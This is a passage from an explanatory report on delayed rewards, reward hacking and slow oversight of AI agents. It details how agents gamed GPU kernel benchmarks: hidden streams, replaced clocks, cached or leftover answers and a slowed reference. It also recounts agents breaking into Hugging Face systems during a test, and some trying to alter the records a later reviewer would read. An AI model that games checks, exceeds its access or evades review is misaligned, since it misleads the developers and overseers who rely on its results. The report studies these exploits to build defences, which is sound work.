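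The researchers found a similar reversal in a real notification system, where the same-day reward ranked five messages in almost the opposite order to their rate of conversions (such as purchases or bookings) over 30 days. The rank correlation was about −0.8, and it became positive when they measured the reward over a longer window. With only five messages, chance would produce a reversal at least this strong about 7 percent of the time, so the artificial test is better evidence for the method.

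Lee and colleagues later ran a new live test using a reward the protocol had chosen. A one-day reward would have favored messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, but the messages differed so little that this ranking was uncertain. The test produced no overall business gain. The team did not randomly assign the old and new rewards, so the test could not show directly whether the protocol helped.

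### The cost of waiting

Lee and colleagues give a rough formula for how long a trustworthy result takes:

time ≈ *τ* + *n*/*v* + *M*,

where *τ* is the delay before the first reward arrives, *n* is the number of updates the program needs, *v* is the number it gets per day, and *M* is the time the real outcome takes to appear. With a seven-day reward, 5,000 updates at 500 a day and a 30-day outcome, the total is 47 days. Doubling the number of users saves only five days. In their simulation, a program with a 14-day delay had not finished learning after 60 days.

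Waiting also makes a decision's effect harder to measure. Suppose a good decision adds $100 to a business, and each day also brings unrelated gains or losses with a standard deviation of $100. After 90 days, the total of those unrelated gains and losses has a standard deviation of about $950, so detecting the decision's effect takes 90 times as many trials as it would after one day. With a longer window, the rater misses less, as in the hindsight theorem, but needs more data.

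Bansal and colleagues reduced this noise by replaying the same morning with the same future random events, which a real business cannot do. But in half of their 16 groups of runs, all four runs succeeded or all four failed, so those groups contributed nothing to training. Four updates used 64 runs and cost about $606. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) see this difficulty as a main reason companies train chatbots on immediate approval. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, but acknowledge that feedback becomes sparser and noisier over longer horizons.

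Late feedback can be useful even when much of it never arrives. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) tested a system that decides what an AI agent handling refunds should remember. In a simulation that delivered about half of the delayed outcomes, learning from them cut losses by 38.5 percent when the system's starting estimates were out of date. When the estimates were already right, the feedback did harm about a fortieth as large as that benefit. The outdated estimates were wrong enough to reverse the system's ranking of its options, so late feedback would be less valuable if the errors were smaller.

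However long developers wait, some consequences will fall outside the window. An agent judged on day 89 could run down its stock or let customers leave just before the end. Bansal and colleagues therefore subtract from its profit the value of stock that will spoil unsold and an estimate of 28 days of lost customer orders. In one training run, the agent bought 3,458 kilograms of produce in the last five days. Before the closing adjustments, its gain of $7,135 was the highest of the four runs from that morning. An $808 charge for unsold stock helped reduce its final profit to $6,276, below the $6,576 it had to beat, so it earned no reward.

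## Timer and cache exploits in code optimization tasks, 2025 to 2026

The consequences in the previous section took days or months to appear. When an AI agent is asked to make code run faster, its reward depends on the measured run time, and the relevant delays last thousandths of a second. Agents have still found ways to earn the reward without speeding up the code.

The usual task is to write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and performs one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 of these tasks. Each supplies a correct reference program, and the agent writes a replacement in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. An automatic scorer runs both programs. It rejects the replacement if the two outputs differ by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise rewards it for

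speedup = reference's running time / replacement's running time.

In code optimization tasks, the scorer usually checks a program's output and measures its running time at different moments. A program can therefore have the right output ready for the check and do little or nothing while it is being timed. This is possible even though the reward looks unusually safe, since nobody has to judge whether an answer is good.

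### Work the timer misses

A GPU works asynchronously. The main processor sends it an instruction and moves on without waiting, so a function call can return before the GPU has finished the work, or even started it. Instructions wait in queues called streams. The GPU runs those within a stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once.

KernelBench timed a program by placing one marker in the main stream before the program's call and another after it. The GPU recorded the time when it reached each marker. If the program put its work in a second stream, the main stream had almost nothing between the markers, so the GPU reached the end marker and recorded the end time immediately. The scorer then waited for all the work to finish before it checked the output, so the answer was complete and correct.

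Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds, and the replacement does exactly the same calculation in a second stream. The timer measures only the 0.1 milliseconds it takes to start that stream, so the scorer reports a 100-fold speedup even though the calculation is no faster.

In July 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues reported this exploit in *CUDA-L1*. They had trained a language model to write kernels, with speedup as the reward. Of the 250 programs the model produced, 82 (32.8 percent) used the loophole, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If that figure is an arithmetic mean and the other 168 programs ran one to three times as fast as the reference, the 82 must have shown speedups averaging about 50-fold.

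Li and colleagues rerun any program with a speedup above 3 on a second GPU. This catches random errors, but a program that runs work on streams the timer misses gets the same false time on any GPU. They also found that changing the model's instructions was not enough, so they make the main stream wait for the program's other streams before the GPU reaches the end marker. In the example, the timer would then read about 10 milliseconds. The final programs had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

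Waiting for work to finish gives an accurate time only if the scorer tracks all of the work. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found that agents working on *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 tasks from NVIDIA, also moved work to background threads and parallel tasks outside the timed stream. Their scorer counts the running threads, forces the GPU to finish hidden work, and bans extra streams. The ban also excludes legitimate programs that use several streams to run faster, but the researchers accept this because the large computations they test seldom benefit from extra streams. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, also restricts extra streams because its software cannot yet track all of them reliably.

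Another trick postpones the work until after the timing. The program returns a placeholder that contains the inputs and instructions for combining them. After the clock stops, the scorer compares the placeholder with the correct answer, which triggers the calculation. GitHub users spotted this in programs from CUDA-L1. The scorer can prevent it by accepting a time only if the output is an ordinary array of numbers already in memory.

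### Tampering with the clock or the reference

A program that runs in the same process as the scorer can also replace the timing function. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a clock that always returns zero, which makes the measured time zero and the speedup infinite. METR saw o3 do something similar by disabling the step that made the timer wait.

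There are two common ways to protect the timer. Lin and colleagues check the memory addresses of the important timing functions before and after each run, since a replacement function would have a different address. The scorer can also keep the clock in a separate process that the program cannot modify.

An agent can inflate its speedup even when the clock is protected, because speedup is a ratio and slowing the reference program raises it. One of the attacking agents in Zhong and colleagues' experiments searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do needless multiplications before each timed run. The reported speedup was 93,862-fold, although the clock was accurate. A subtler version turns on a fast arithmetic mode for the agent's replacement program and turns it off before the reference runs.

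### Old answers in place of new ones

Single timings are noisy, so a scorer runs each program many times, often on the same inputs. A program can do the calculation once, store the answer, and return the stored copy on every later run. If the calculation takes 10 milliseconds and fetching the copy takes 0.1, each later run appears 100 times faster.

The programs in CUDA-L1 decided when to use the stored answer by checking the input's memory address, but the numbers at an address can change. When the scorer put new inputs at an old address, the program returned the answer to the previous problem. The correctness check should have rejected that answer, but Li and colleagues found a few cases in which it differed from the correct one by less than the check's tolerance.

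A program can even return an answer it never computed. Zhong and colleagues cite a post-mortem on the AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The exploit works as follows:

1. The reference program runs, and the scorer releases the memory that contains its answer.
2. The replacement asks for a block of memory for its own answer.
3. The memory manager hands it the block it has just released, without erasing the contents.
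4. The replacement returns the block untouched, and the scorer finds the correct answer in it.

The post-mortem's example was a task to multiply triangular matrices. Running the reference and the replacement in separate processes should prevent this, because each process then manages its own memory.

Lin and colleagues saw a program that both hid work and reused an old answer. It used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU instructions that the GPU can replay with little overhead. The program ran the real calculation on a different stream, so the recording left it out. The first pass computed the correct answer and stored it in the output memory. The timed replays did nothing, so the old answer was still there.

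The main defense against stored answers is to change the inputs. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before every timed run and shift their location by 256 bytes each time, so an address never matches an earlier one. But the copy contains the same numbers, so a program could still recognize it by reading a few of them. To catch this, they have a language model read the code before it runs. They also check correctness several times with new random inputs, which stops programs that do the work only until they pass once.

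Gao and colleagues at Huawei offer a second check that generates new inputs, adds 0.01 to every decimal number and runs the program again. A program that returned its first answer again would fail. But the check is optional, and the default scoring process runs only one trial. Their paper gives no counts of exploits, so it doesn't show how much the check matters in practice.

### What is stale and what is not

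The cache exploits resemble mutual fund timing more closely than the timer exploits do, but the resemblance is partial. A fund trader bought or sold at an old price computed by the fund, whereas a caching program returns its own old result. The clock reading is accurate, since the program does return in 0.1 milliseconds. The scorer wrongly applies a verdict from one run to later runs in which the program computes nothing. That verdict is the nearest equivalent of a stale NAV. The stored answer is wrong only if the inputs have changed.

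The timer exploits rely on a current reading of the wrong interval, not a stale signal. It would help to time all the work, but not to take readings more often.

### How often agents cheat

Lin and colleagues counted the exploits they detected while their own AI agents worked on the 235 tasks. They rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions, or 14.5 percent.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
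|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |

The most common exploit, using less precise numbers, has nothing to do with time. Such numbers are faster to multiply, and the small errors may pass the correctness check. The two main timer exploits together were about three and a half times as common as stored answers. These counts include only exploits that the checks and reviewers caught. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code, which reviewers could not inspect by reading the source.

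Hidden streams appeared in 2.5 percent of these submissions, compared with 32.8 percent of the programs in CUDA-L1. One likely reason is that training in CUDA-L1 rewarded the trick and so made it more common. Lin and colleagues instead rejected cheating submissions and passed only valid ones to the next group of agents as starting points. The two projects also used different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much training contributed.

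Li and colleagues also limit how much an undetected exploit can affect training. They convert each reward to the number of standard deviations above or below average and cut it off at 1.5. A false 100-fold speedup then has no more influence than a good legitimate result, though its reward is still positive, so training can still reinforce it. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model compares the program with the three most similar cases in a database of known exploits.

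### Testing inside a full application

Another approach is to measure speed as users experience it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from changes developers made to widely used AI software. Each task is to write a kernel in Triton, a language that simplifies GPU programming. The benchmark installs the new kernel in the original software, runs a language model with that software, and measures how long a separate program waits for the response.

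A kernel that hides its work in another stream gains nothing when it runs inside the software that serves a language model, because the software needs the kernel's output for its next step. If the software waits for the hidden work, the response takes longer, and if it doesn't wait, it uses unfinished numbers and the language model makes mistakes. Returning stored answers should fail too, because the software calls the kernel thousands of times on changing data. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel can't access.

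These arguments are based on the design, and Huang and colleagues do not report trying the exploits against it. They test the language model's accuracy and speed separately, which may leave a gap. A kernel that could tell the two tests apart might calculate properly in the accuracy test and skip work in the speed test. Checking the model's responses in the speed test would close that gap.

Small improvements are also hard to detect in full applications. If a kernel accounts for 1 percent of the response time, doubling its speed shortens the response by 0.5 percent. The researchers' measurements varied by about 1 percent from run to run, which would hide this improvement. Rewards based on long-term outcomes have the same drawback.

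The wider test also catches problems other than cheating. On average, the five model configurations in the study passed every test of the kernel alone on 43 percent of tasks, but succeeded on only 19 percent when the kernel also had to preserve the language model's accuracy and keep the response nearly as fast as the developers' own version. Rounding differences small enough to pass the tests of the kernel alone could build up over thousands of calls.

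### Correcting the baseline and the test inputs

Even an accurate timer gives misleading speedups if the reference is unnecessarily slow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench ran its reference without TF32, a fast mode for matrix multiplication that NVIDIA's main AI processors have had since 2020. A model could therefore get a large speedup by changing a single setting that most engineers would already have enabled. The baseline was too slow from the start, rather than becoming outdated, because TF32 was already several years old when KernelBench appeared.

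The Meta and Stanford researchers turned on TF32 for the reference and added hidden correctness tests that multiplied the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. In May 2026 they tested seven models, giving each five independent attempts per task and keeping the fastest correct program. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43 under the old rules and 0.88 under the new ones, so even its programs were typically slower than the reference.

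The new baseline alone affected 21.2 percent of tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6 percent, and both affected another 2.4 percent. The clearest exploit involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that identified the test input by its size and returned it unchanged, for a 374-fold speedup. The program used no stored answer or false clock. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the exploit.

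Two language models reviewed the 453 programs that still beat the reference after the new tests. They agreed that six were suspicious, and four of those were exploits. The Sakana system had also returned all zeros for a task whose correct answer is almost exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues dropped three such tasks because none of the input changes they tried could expose a program that does nothing.

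The models had no chance to test and revise their programs, so the 0.88 figure does not show that AI-written kernels are generally slow. GPT-5.5 also reached a speedup of 1.63 on one group of tasks in a lower-precision number format, where the reference already used the fast hardware.

Newer agents do much better without a budget limit. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) tested 28 models on 30 scientific computing tasks and compared each program with a roofline bound, the fastest time the hardware should allow for the original method. On average, Gemini 4 Neon's programs ran 2.0 times as fast as that bound, and Claude Opus 5.5's ran 1.6 times as fast.

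NVIDIA's and Huawei's benchmarks both flag a result for review when a program beats the hardware's supposed limit. *Omokage* shows that such a program is not necessarily cheating. In 103 cases, programs beat the limit with the original method and still passed the correctness tests, by using faster units on the chip or moving less data. Others used better mathematical methods.

The agents in *Omokage* could not see the scoring code. The researchers describe two exploits from an earlier round, both of which relied on inputs that made the task easier. One task was to find the shortest routes through a network. The random test data included so many zero-length links that every distance was zero, and four models exploited this. In the other task, five models used a fast method that works only on a special kind of matrix, which the task had told them to expect. After the researchers switched to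 more realistic inputs and reran every agent, only one program beat the bound on either task, and it used less precise arithmetic.

### Setting one agent to attack and another to repair

Most of these defenses came after someone noticed a particular exploit. Zhong and colleagues tried to find and fix exploits automatically, with a loop of three roles:

1. A hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task.
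2. A fixer changes the scorer to block the exploit the hacker found.
3. A solver submits an honest solution. If the new scorer rejects it, the loop discards the change.

The loop then repeats, and the hacker has to find a new exploit. The researchers let the hacker read the scorer's code and let fixers share repairs across tasks. They ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer.

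To test the result, the researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports, including hidden streams, stored answers, leftover memory and false clocks. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out these exploits on one task and to invent its own attacks. An attack counted as successful if it passed the correctness check with a reported speedup of at least 12x.

| Version of the scorer | Known exploits that succeeded | The model's own attacks that succeeded | Honest programs accepted |
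|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, after relaxing two rules | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, after relaxing two rules | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The scorer from round 5 looked secure because it rejected honest programs as well as attacks. One of its two excessive rules blocked the standard way of submitting a CUDA program. The loop did not detect the problem because the solver on these tasks was the reference program, which never used that method. After a fixer relaxed both rules, most of the model's own attacks worked again. By the final round, the scorer could block the attacks and still accept honest programs.

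One repair was also undone during the experiment. In round 11, a fixer noticed that honest programs no longer worked and narrowed the rule responsible, but over the next two rounds the loop copied the original rule back from other tasks. Shared repairs were otherwise valuable, and every defense in the final scorer for the test task came from work on other tasks.

There is good evidence that the defenses work against models stronger than the one that built them. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61 percent of its own attacks on the original scorer and in none of its attacks on the final one. Access to the scorer's code and the shared repairs seem to explain much of the improvement. When the loop ran without either, Opus still succeeded 61 percent of the time.

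The evidence that the defenses will last is weaker. Each model made 49 attacks of its own, and zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The attacking models also got no feedback on whether an attack had worked, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the scorer. A policy in training gets a reward after every attempt, so it can discover a gap by trial and error without seeing the code. The hacker inside the loop was also still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after 14 rounds. The researchers recommend updating the hacker as models improve.

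KernelBench is also an easy case, because all of the tasks in the experiment use the same scorer. The researchers also ran the loop on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of varied computer tasks that are each checked differently. There, the loop reduced the success rate of known exploits only from 50 to 39 percent, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks from 39 to 17 percent. The share of legitimate solutions that the scorers accepted also fell, from 76 to 65 percent.

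Some of these tasks have no adequate check. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, a file the agent has overwritten this way looks the same as one it has only deleted, so changing the scorer cannot solve the problem.

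## Delays in automated oversight of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A scorer can throw out a GPU program that cheats, and little harm is done. But many AI agents now work on live computer systems, where they send messages, change files and run commands for hours at a time. A harmful action there has usually had its effect by the time someone reviews it, and the agent may have done more since.

### From action to correction

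Oversight of an agent usually runs in a fixed order. The agent acts, software logs the action, an automated monitor reviews the log, a person looks at what the monitor flagged, someone halts the agent, and staff try to correct the damage. Each step waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. An agent that takes *v* actions a minute will take about

*v* × (*D*ₗₒg + *D*ₘₒₙᵢₜₒᵣ + *D*ₚₑᵣₛₒₙ + *D*ₕₐₗₜ)

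more actions before it stops, where each *D* is the delay at one step in minutes.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that an AI monitor reviewed the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion and covered 99.9 percent of their traffic. If an agent did something harmful one hour into a ten-hour job, the review could therefore come nine and a half hours later.

By August, OpenAI had a system that begins checking earlier. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough reviewers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes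 that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes the shortest of these delays. The central system it describes halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

The timeline below puts these limits together for a single harmful action.

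| Time | Step | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent takes the action | |
| 10:00:05 | Software logs it | Assumed |
| 10:05:00 | A detector flags it | Assumed |
| 10:35:00 | Staff receive an alert | OpenAI's 30-minute goal |
| 11:05:00 | Staff cannot rule out a real problem and order a pause | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
| 11:05:35 | The model's output stops | OpenAI's 35-second limit |
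| Afternoon | Staff start to correct the damage | Assumed |

Lilienthal and Hong, who studied the check-to-use gap, measured an average of 1.77 seconds between linked tool calls in an agent built on GPT-4o. At that pace, the agent in the timeline would make about 2,200 more calls before it stopped, only 20 of them during the final 35 seconds, when it is being halted. The real number could be much lower, because OpenAI's figures are upper limits and an agent that reasons for longer makes fewer calls. Halting takes less than 1 percent of the total time, so nearly all the possible improvement would come from shortening the two half-hour periods before it. Neither period begins unless a detector flags the action.

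An order to stop can also fail. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that OpenAI developed its new system, Control Room, partly because an alert did not lead to the expected halt. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a harmless example from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post results only to Slack, but the model also submitted them to the contest's public page. The company quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. A leaked password or private customer file would be just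 as hard to take back.

### The dates of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The delays were far longer than those in the timeline, based on dates mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
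| May 12 | First sign of the behavior, in a training run |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees some of it |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage |
| July 8 | OpenAI has restarted the tests, and the behavior returns |
| July 9–11 | The attack begins |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
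| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Accounts differ on when the attack began. Fortune (2026), relying on Hugging Face, dates it from July 9 to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the start on July 11. The two start dates probably mark different events, since, according to OpenAI's chronology, its agents entered another company's system on July 9 and Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

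Whichever of these dates is used, more than a week passed between the start of the attack and the day OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The alert came 68 days after the first sign in May.

Slow monitoring only partly explains this, because OpenAI was not running its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behavior, and the monitor may do worse on something new.

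The longest delay was inside OpenAI. A team had seen some of the behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others, much as the SEC had failed to act on an insider's documents before the fund scandal. A 35-second halt helps only if people know there is something to halt. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

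### Approval before an action, or review after it

The delay after a harmful action would not matter if someone had to approve every action first. But the agent would have to wait for each approval, and reviewing the requests would take up the overseer's time and attention. At 200 requests a day and one minute per request, the reviews would take more than three hours, and the last request would be unlikely to get the same care as the first.

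*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a review of human oversight that found users caught between "approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy". It also cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent systems, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

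Software can approve some actions. One system in the survey checks a strict policy before every tool call, and its developers report that attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 percent to zero. This protection depends on how well the policy is written and on nobody having compromised the enforcement software.

A rough rule for when approval is worth its cost comes from comparing averages. Let *c* be the cost of one approval, *p* the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the harm that a later review could not undo, and *q* the chance that the approver catches it. Approval pays if

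*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

If an approval costs $1, one action in 10,000 is harmful and the approver catches half of the harmful ones, approval is worthwhile only for actions that could do more than $20,000 of lasting damage. Asking for approval of everything lowers *q*, the share of harmful actions caught, because approvers stop reading the requests. This is a reason to require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending money or publishing a document.

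Approving actions one at a time can also let through a result nobody would have approved, because each step can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI found this problem with a long-running agent and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. The user then decides whether to let the agent continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The replay is only a rough test because the agents did not always repeat their original behavior.

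Later review burdens the user less, but OpenAI estimates that its monitoring still takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. False alarms also interrupt people. The first version of the session monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has been adjusting it to reduce these interruptions.

Most systems will need both methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, combines isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions with later monitoring. Isolation makes review more useful because mistakes that stay inside a test environment are easier to reverse. The *Balkanization* survey describes one such environment, which groups an agent's actions into reversible units. The environment's developers report that every attempt to undo them succeeded, but this works only for changes inside the environment and can't recall an email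 that has left it.

### When the facts change after the check

Approval can also go out of date. Suppose you look at a joint bank account at breakfast, see $500, and send a $400 payment at lunch. The payment fails because your spouse withdrew $200 in between, even though the balance was correct when you checked it. The time between checking the balance and sending the payment is the check-to-use gap, and a bank closes it by checking the balance and deducting the money in a single step.

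Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses on their benchmark of 66 tasks. They rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that leave a gap between checking and acting, used software to watch for risky pairs of tool calls, and combined those pairs into single tools that check and act together. With all three defenses in place, the share of runs containing a flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

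The drop in flawed runs, from about eight of 66 tasks to five, is weak evidence and could easily be chance. Rewriting the requests had reduced the number of flawed plans only from 55 to 53. The starting rate of 12 percent also looks too low given those 55 plans. The detection software caught only 14 percent of the agent's flawed plans, and 14 percent of 55 is about eight, or 12 percent of all 66 tasks. The reported figures may therefore count only the flaws the software recognized, in which case both leave out most flawed runs.

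Fusing the tools had a much clearer effect. If a shared file changes at random about once an hour, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing during a 1.77-second gap and about a 1 in 45,000 chance during a 0.08-second gap. However, an attacker who can see when the agent checks the file can try to change it just afterward. A shorter gap makes that harder but not impossible.

There is little other research. The *Balkanization* survey, published in 2026, covers 39 papers on the security of the systems in which agents run, and only two of them are mainly about the check-to-use gap. The search terms included the gap's technical name, so the low number probably isn't due to how the search was done. The second of these papers found the problem in ten open-source agents that use web browsers, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Only one of the 39 papers proposes a way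 to judge actions afterward from a record, compared with 16 in categories that mostly try to control actions before or as they happen.

The survey traces the gap to a broader fault, that authorization is "checked once and trusted forever". A permission given to an agent for one part of a job may stay valid after that part is finished. Versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. That flaw, which Anthropic has fixed, would have helped the author of a malicious project.

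Most check-to-use cases, including this one and the joint account, are caused by an outsider or an accident. An agent could also exploit the gap between check and use by editing a file after a monitor approves it and then running the edited version. Lilienthal and Hong did not test this. The remedy would be similar, since the system could run the exact copy that the monitor read.

### Do agents time their behavior to the delay?

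There is very little evidence that agents deliberately exploit slow review. To do so, an agent would have to know roughly when the review comes and change its behavior accordingly, as fund traders did with the 4:00 price. For example, it might save a forbidden action for the last minutes of a job.

The most common problem that OpenAI's monitor found in the company's coding agents in early 2026 was an obsession with completing the task or seeming to, according to a researcher who worked on the monitor. The company reported no real cases of sabotage or scheming. Answering a reader's question, the researcher wrote that "the goals seem myopic", meaning that the models did not seem to care what happened long after their task was over.

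That remark came before the Hugging Face incident, which is the best available test of whether it still holds. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is also a short-term goal. But some agents expected a scorer to read the record of their work later and looked for ways to alter it. These agents considered what a future review would find, but not how long it would take. OpenAI had not included the check they expected.

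These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. An agent that successfully hid its actions from review would also be the hardest to find in any such study.

Short-sightedness is only partly reassuring. An agent that cares about nothing after its task ends has no reason to plan around next week's review, but the review also gives it no reason to behave well. If training rewards the agent when the task ends and ignores what reviewers find later, it can reinforce misbehavior that the review would have caught. This would happen without any planning by the agent, as it did with the thermostat that learned to switch off early.

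Two experiments could help separate these possibilities. In the first, researchers could give the same tasks to two groups of agents, tell one that a monitor will review each action within a minute and the other that the review will come the next day, and compare how often each group breaks the rules. A higher rate in the second group would be evidence of deliberate timing. To test for unplanned timing, they could train two copies of a model with different review delays, without telling either about the delay, and see whether the copies came to behave differently. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

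## Which fund remedies carry over to AI training and oversight

Each fund remedy made it harder for traders to predict the price revision, act before it or keep the gain. AI developers have measures that limit a policy in the same ways. No published study appears to compare the two sets of remedies, so the pairings below are an interpretation.

| Fund remedy | Nearest AI measure |
|---|---|
| Fair value pricing | Updating the reward model, or running the check again |
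| Redemption fee | A penalty subtracted from the reward |
| Limit on round trips | A limit on attempts or submissions |
| Pricing orders at the next day's NAV | Withholding the reward until an audit or a real outcome |
| Tracing and prosecution | Logs that link each reward to a run, and penalties for exploits found later |

### Refreshing the signal

For a reward model, the equivalent of fair value pricing is collecting new human judgments on the policy's latest answers. For a GPU program, the equivalent is running it again on new inputs without letting it access stored results, which is why Lin and colleagues clear the processor's cache.

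A scorer can refresh every result because reruns are quick. Human judgments take much longer, so developers update a reward model in rounds, and the policy can exploit the model's errors between rounds. Funds that corrected their prices only after the market moved half a percent also left some errors uncorrected. But those errors stayed small, whereas a policy can keep increasing the reward model's error until the next round.

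### Charging for fast action

Redemption fees applied to every early seller, and the KL penalty in RLHF is similarly indiscriminate. When Ackermann and colleagues loosened the penalty, they found that it discourages real improvement as well as exploitation.

A penalty can be more selective if a monitor recognizes cheating, but like a redemption fee, it has to be large enough to deter it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on coding problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Penalties half the size of the reward for a correct solution did not reduce the cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. The starting rates were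 high because the prompts permitted cheating.

### Limiting attempts

A limit on attempts is of little use in training, because reinforcement learning works by trying things many times. Wong and colleagues used about 100,000 answers in each of their coding runs.

Limits are more useful for public rankings. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If a company tested 27 equally good variants and published only the best score, chance alone would make that score about two standard errors too high on average. With five variants, the score would still be about 1.2 standard errors too high, so a limit on variants has to be strict to help much.

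Agents can get around limits by sharing what they learn, much as fund traders did by switching companies. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used the same message board, so one agent's attempt could help many others.

### Withholding the reward until the audit

The counterpart of next-day pricing is to withhold the reward until an audit is complete or the real outcome is known. The closest existing method is the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested, though those ratings rely on a simulated outcome.

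Suppose an exploit scores 1, honest work averages 0.6, and an audit catches half of the exploits. If training uses the scores from before the audit, every exploit counts as 1, so training reinforces even the exploits that the audit later catches.

Now suppose the developer waits for the audit and gives a reward of zero to every exploit it catches. An exploit then averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and honest work pays more. If the audit catches a fraction *d* of exploits, honest work wins when

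1 − *d* < 0.6, or *d* > 0.4.

The break-even detection rate is therefore 40 percent. Hochberg's mathematical model of training gives the same condition. In his version, success gives a reward of 1, from which honest work subtracts *e* and cheating subtracts *k*, so honest work yields more when *d* + *k* > *e*. The example corresponds to *e* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.

| Average reward for honest work | Break-even detection rate |
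|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0 | 100% |

The last row describes a task the agent cannot solve honestly, where any chance of getting away with an exploit makes the exploit worthwhile. Such tasks were a serious problem in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. According to Hochberg, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

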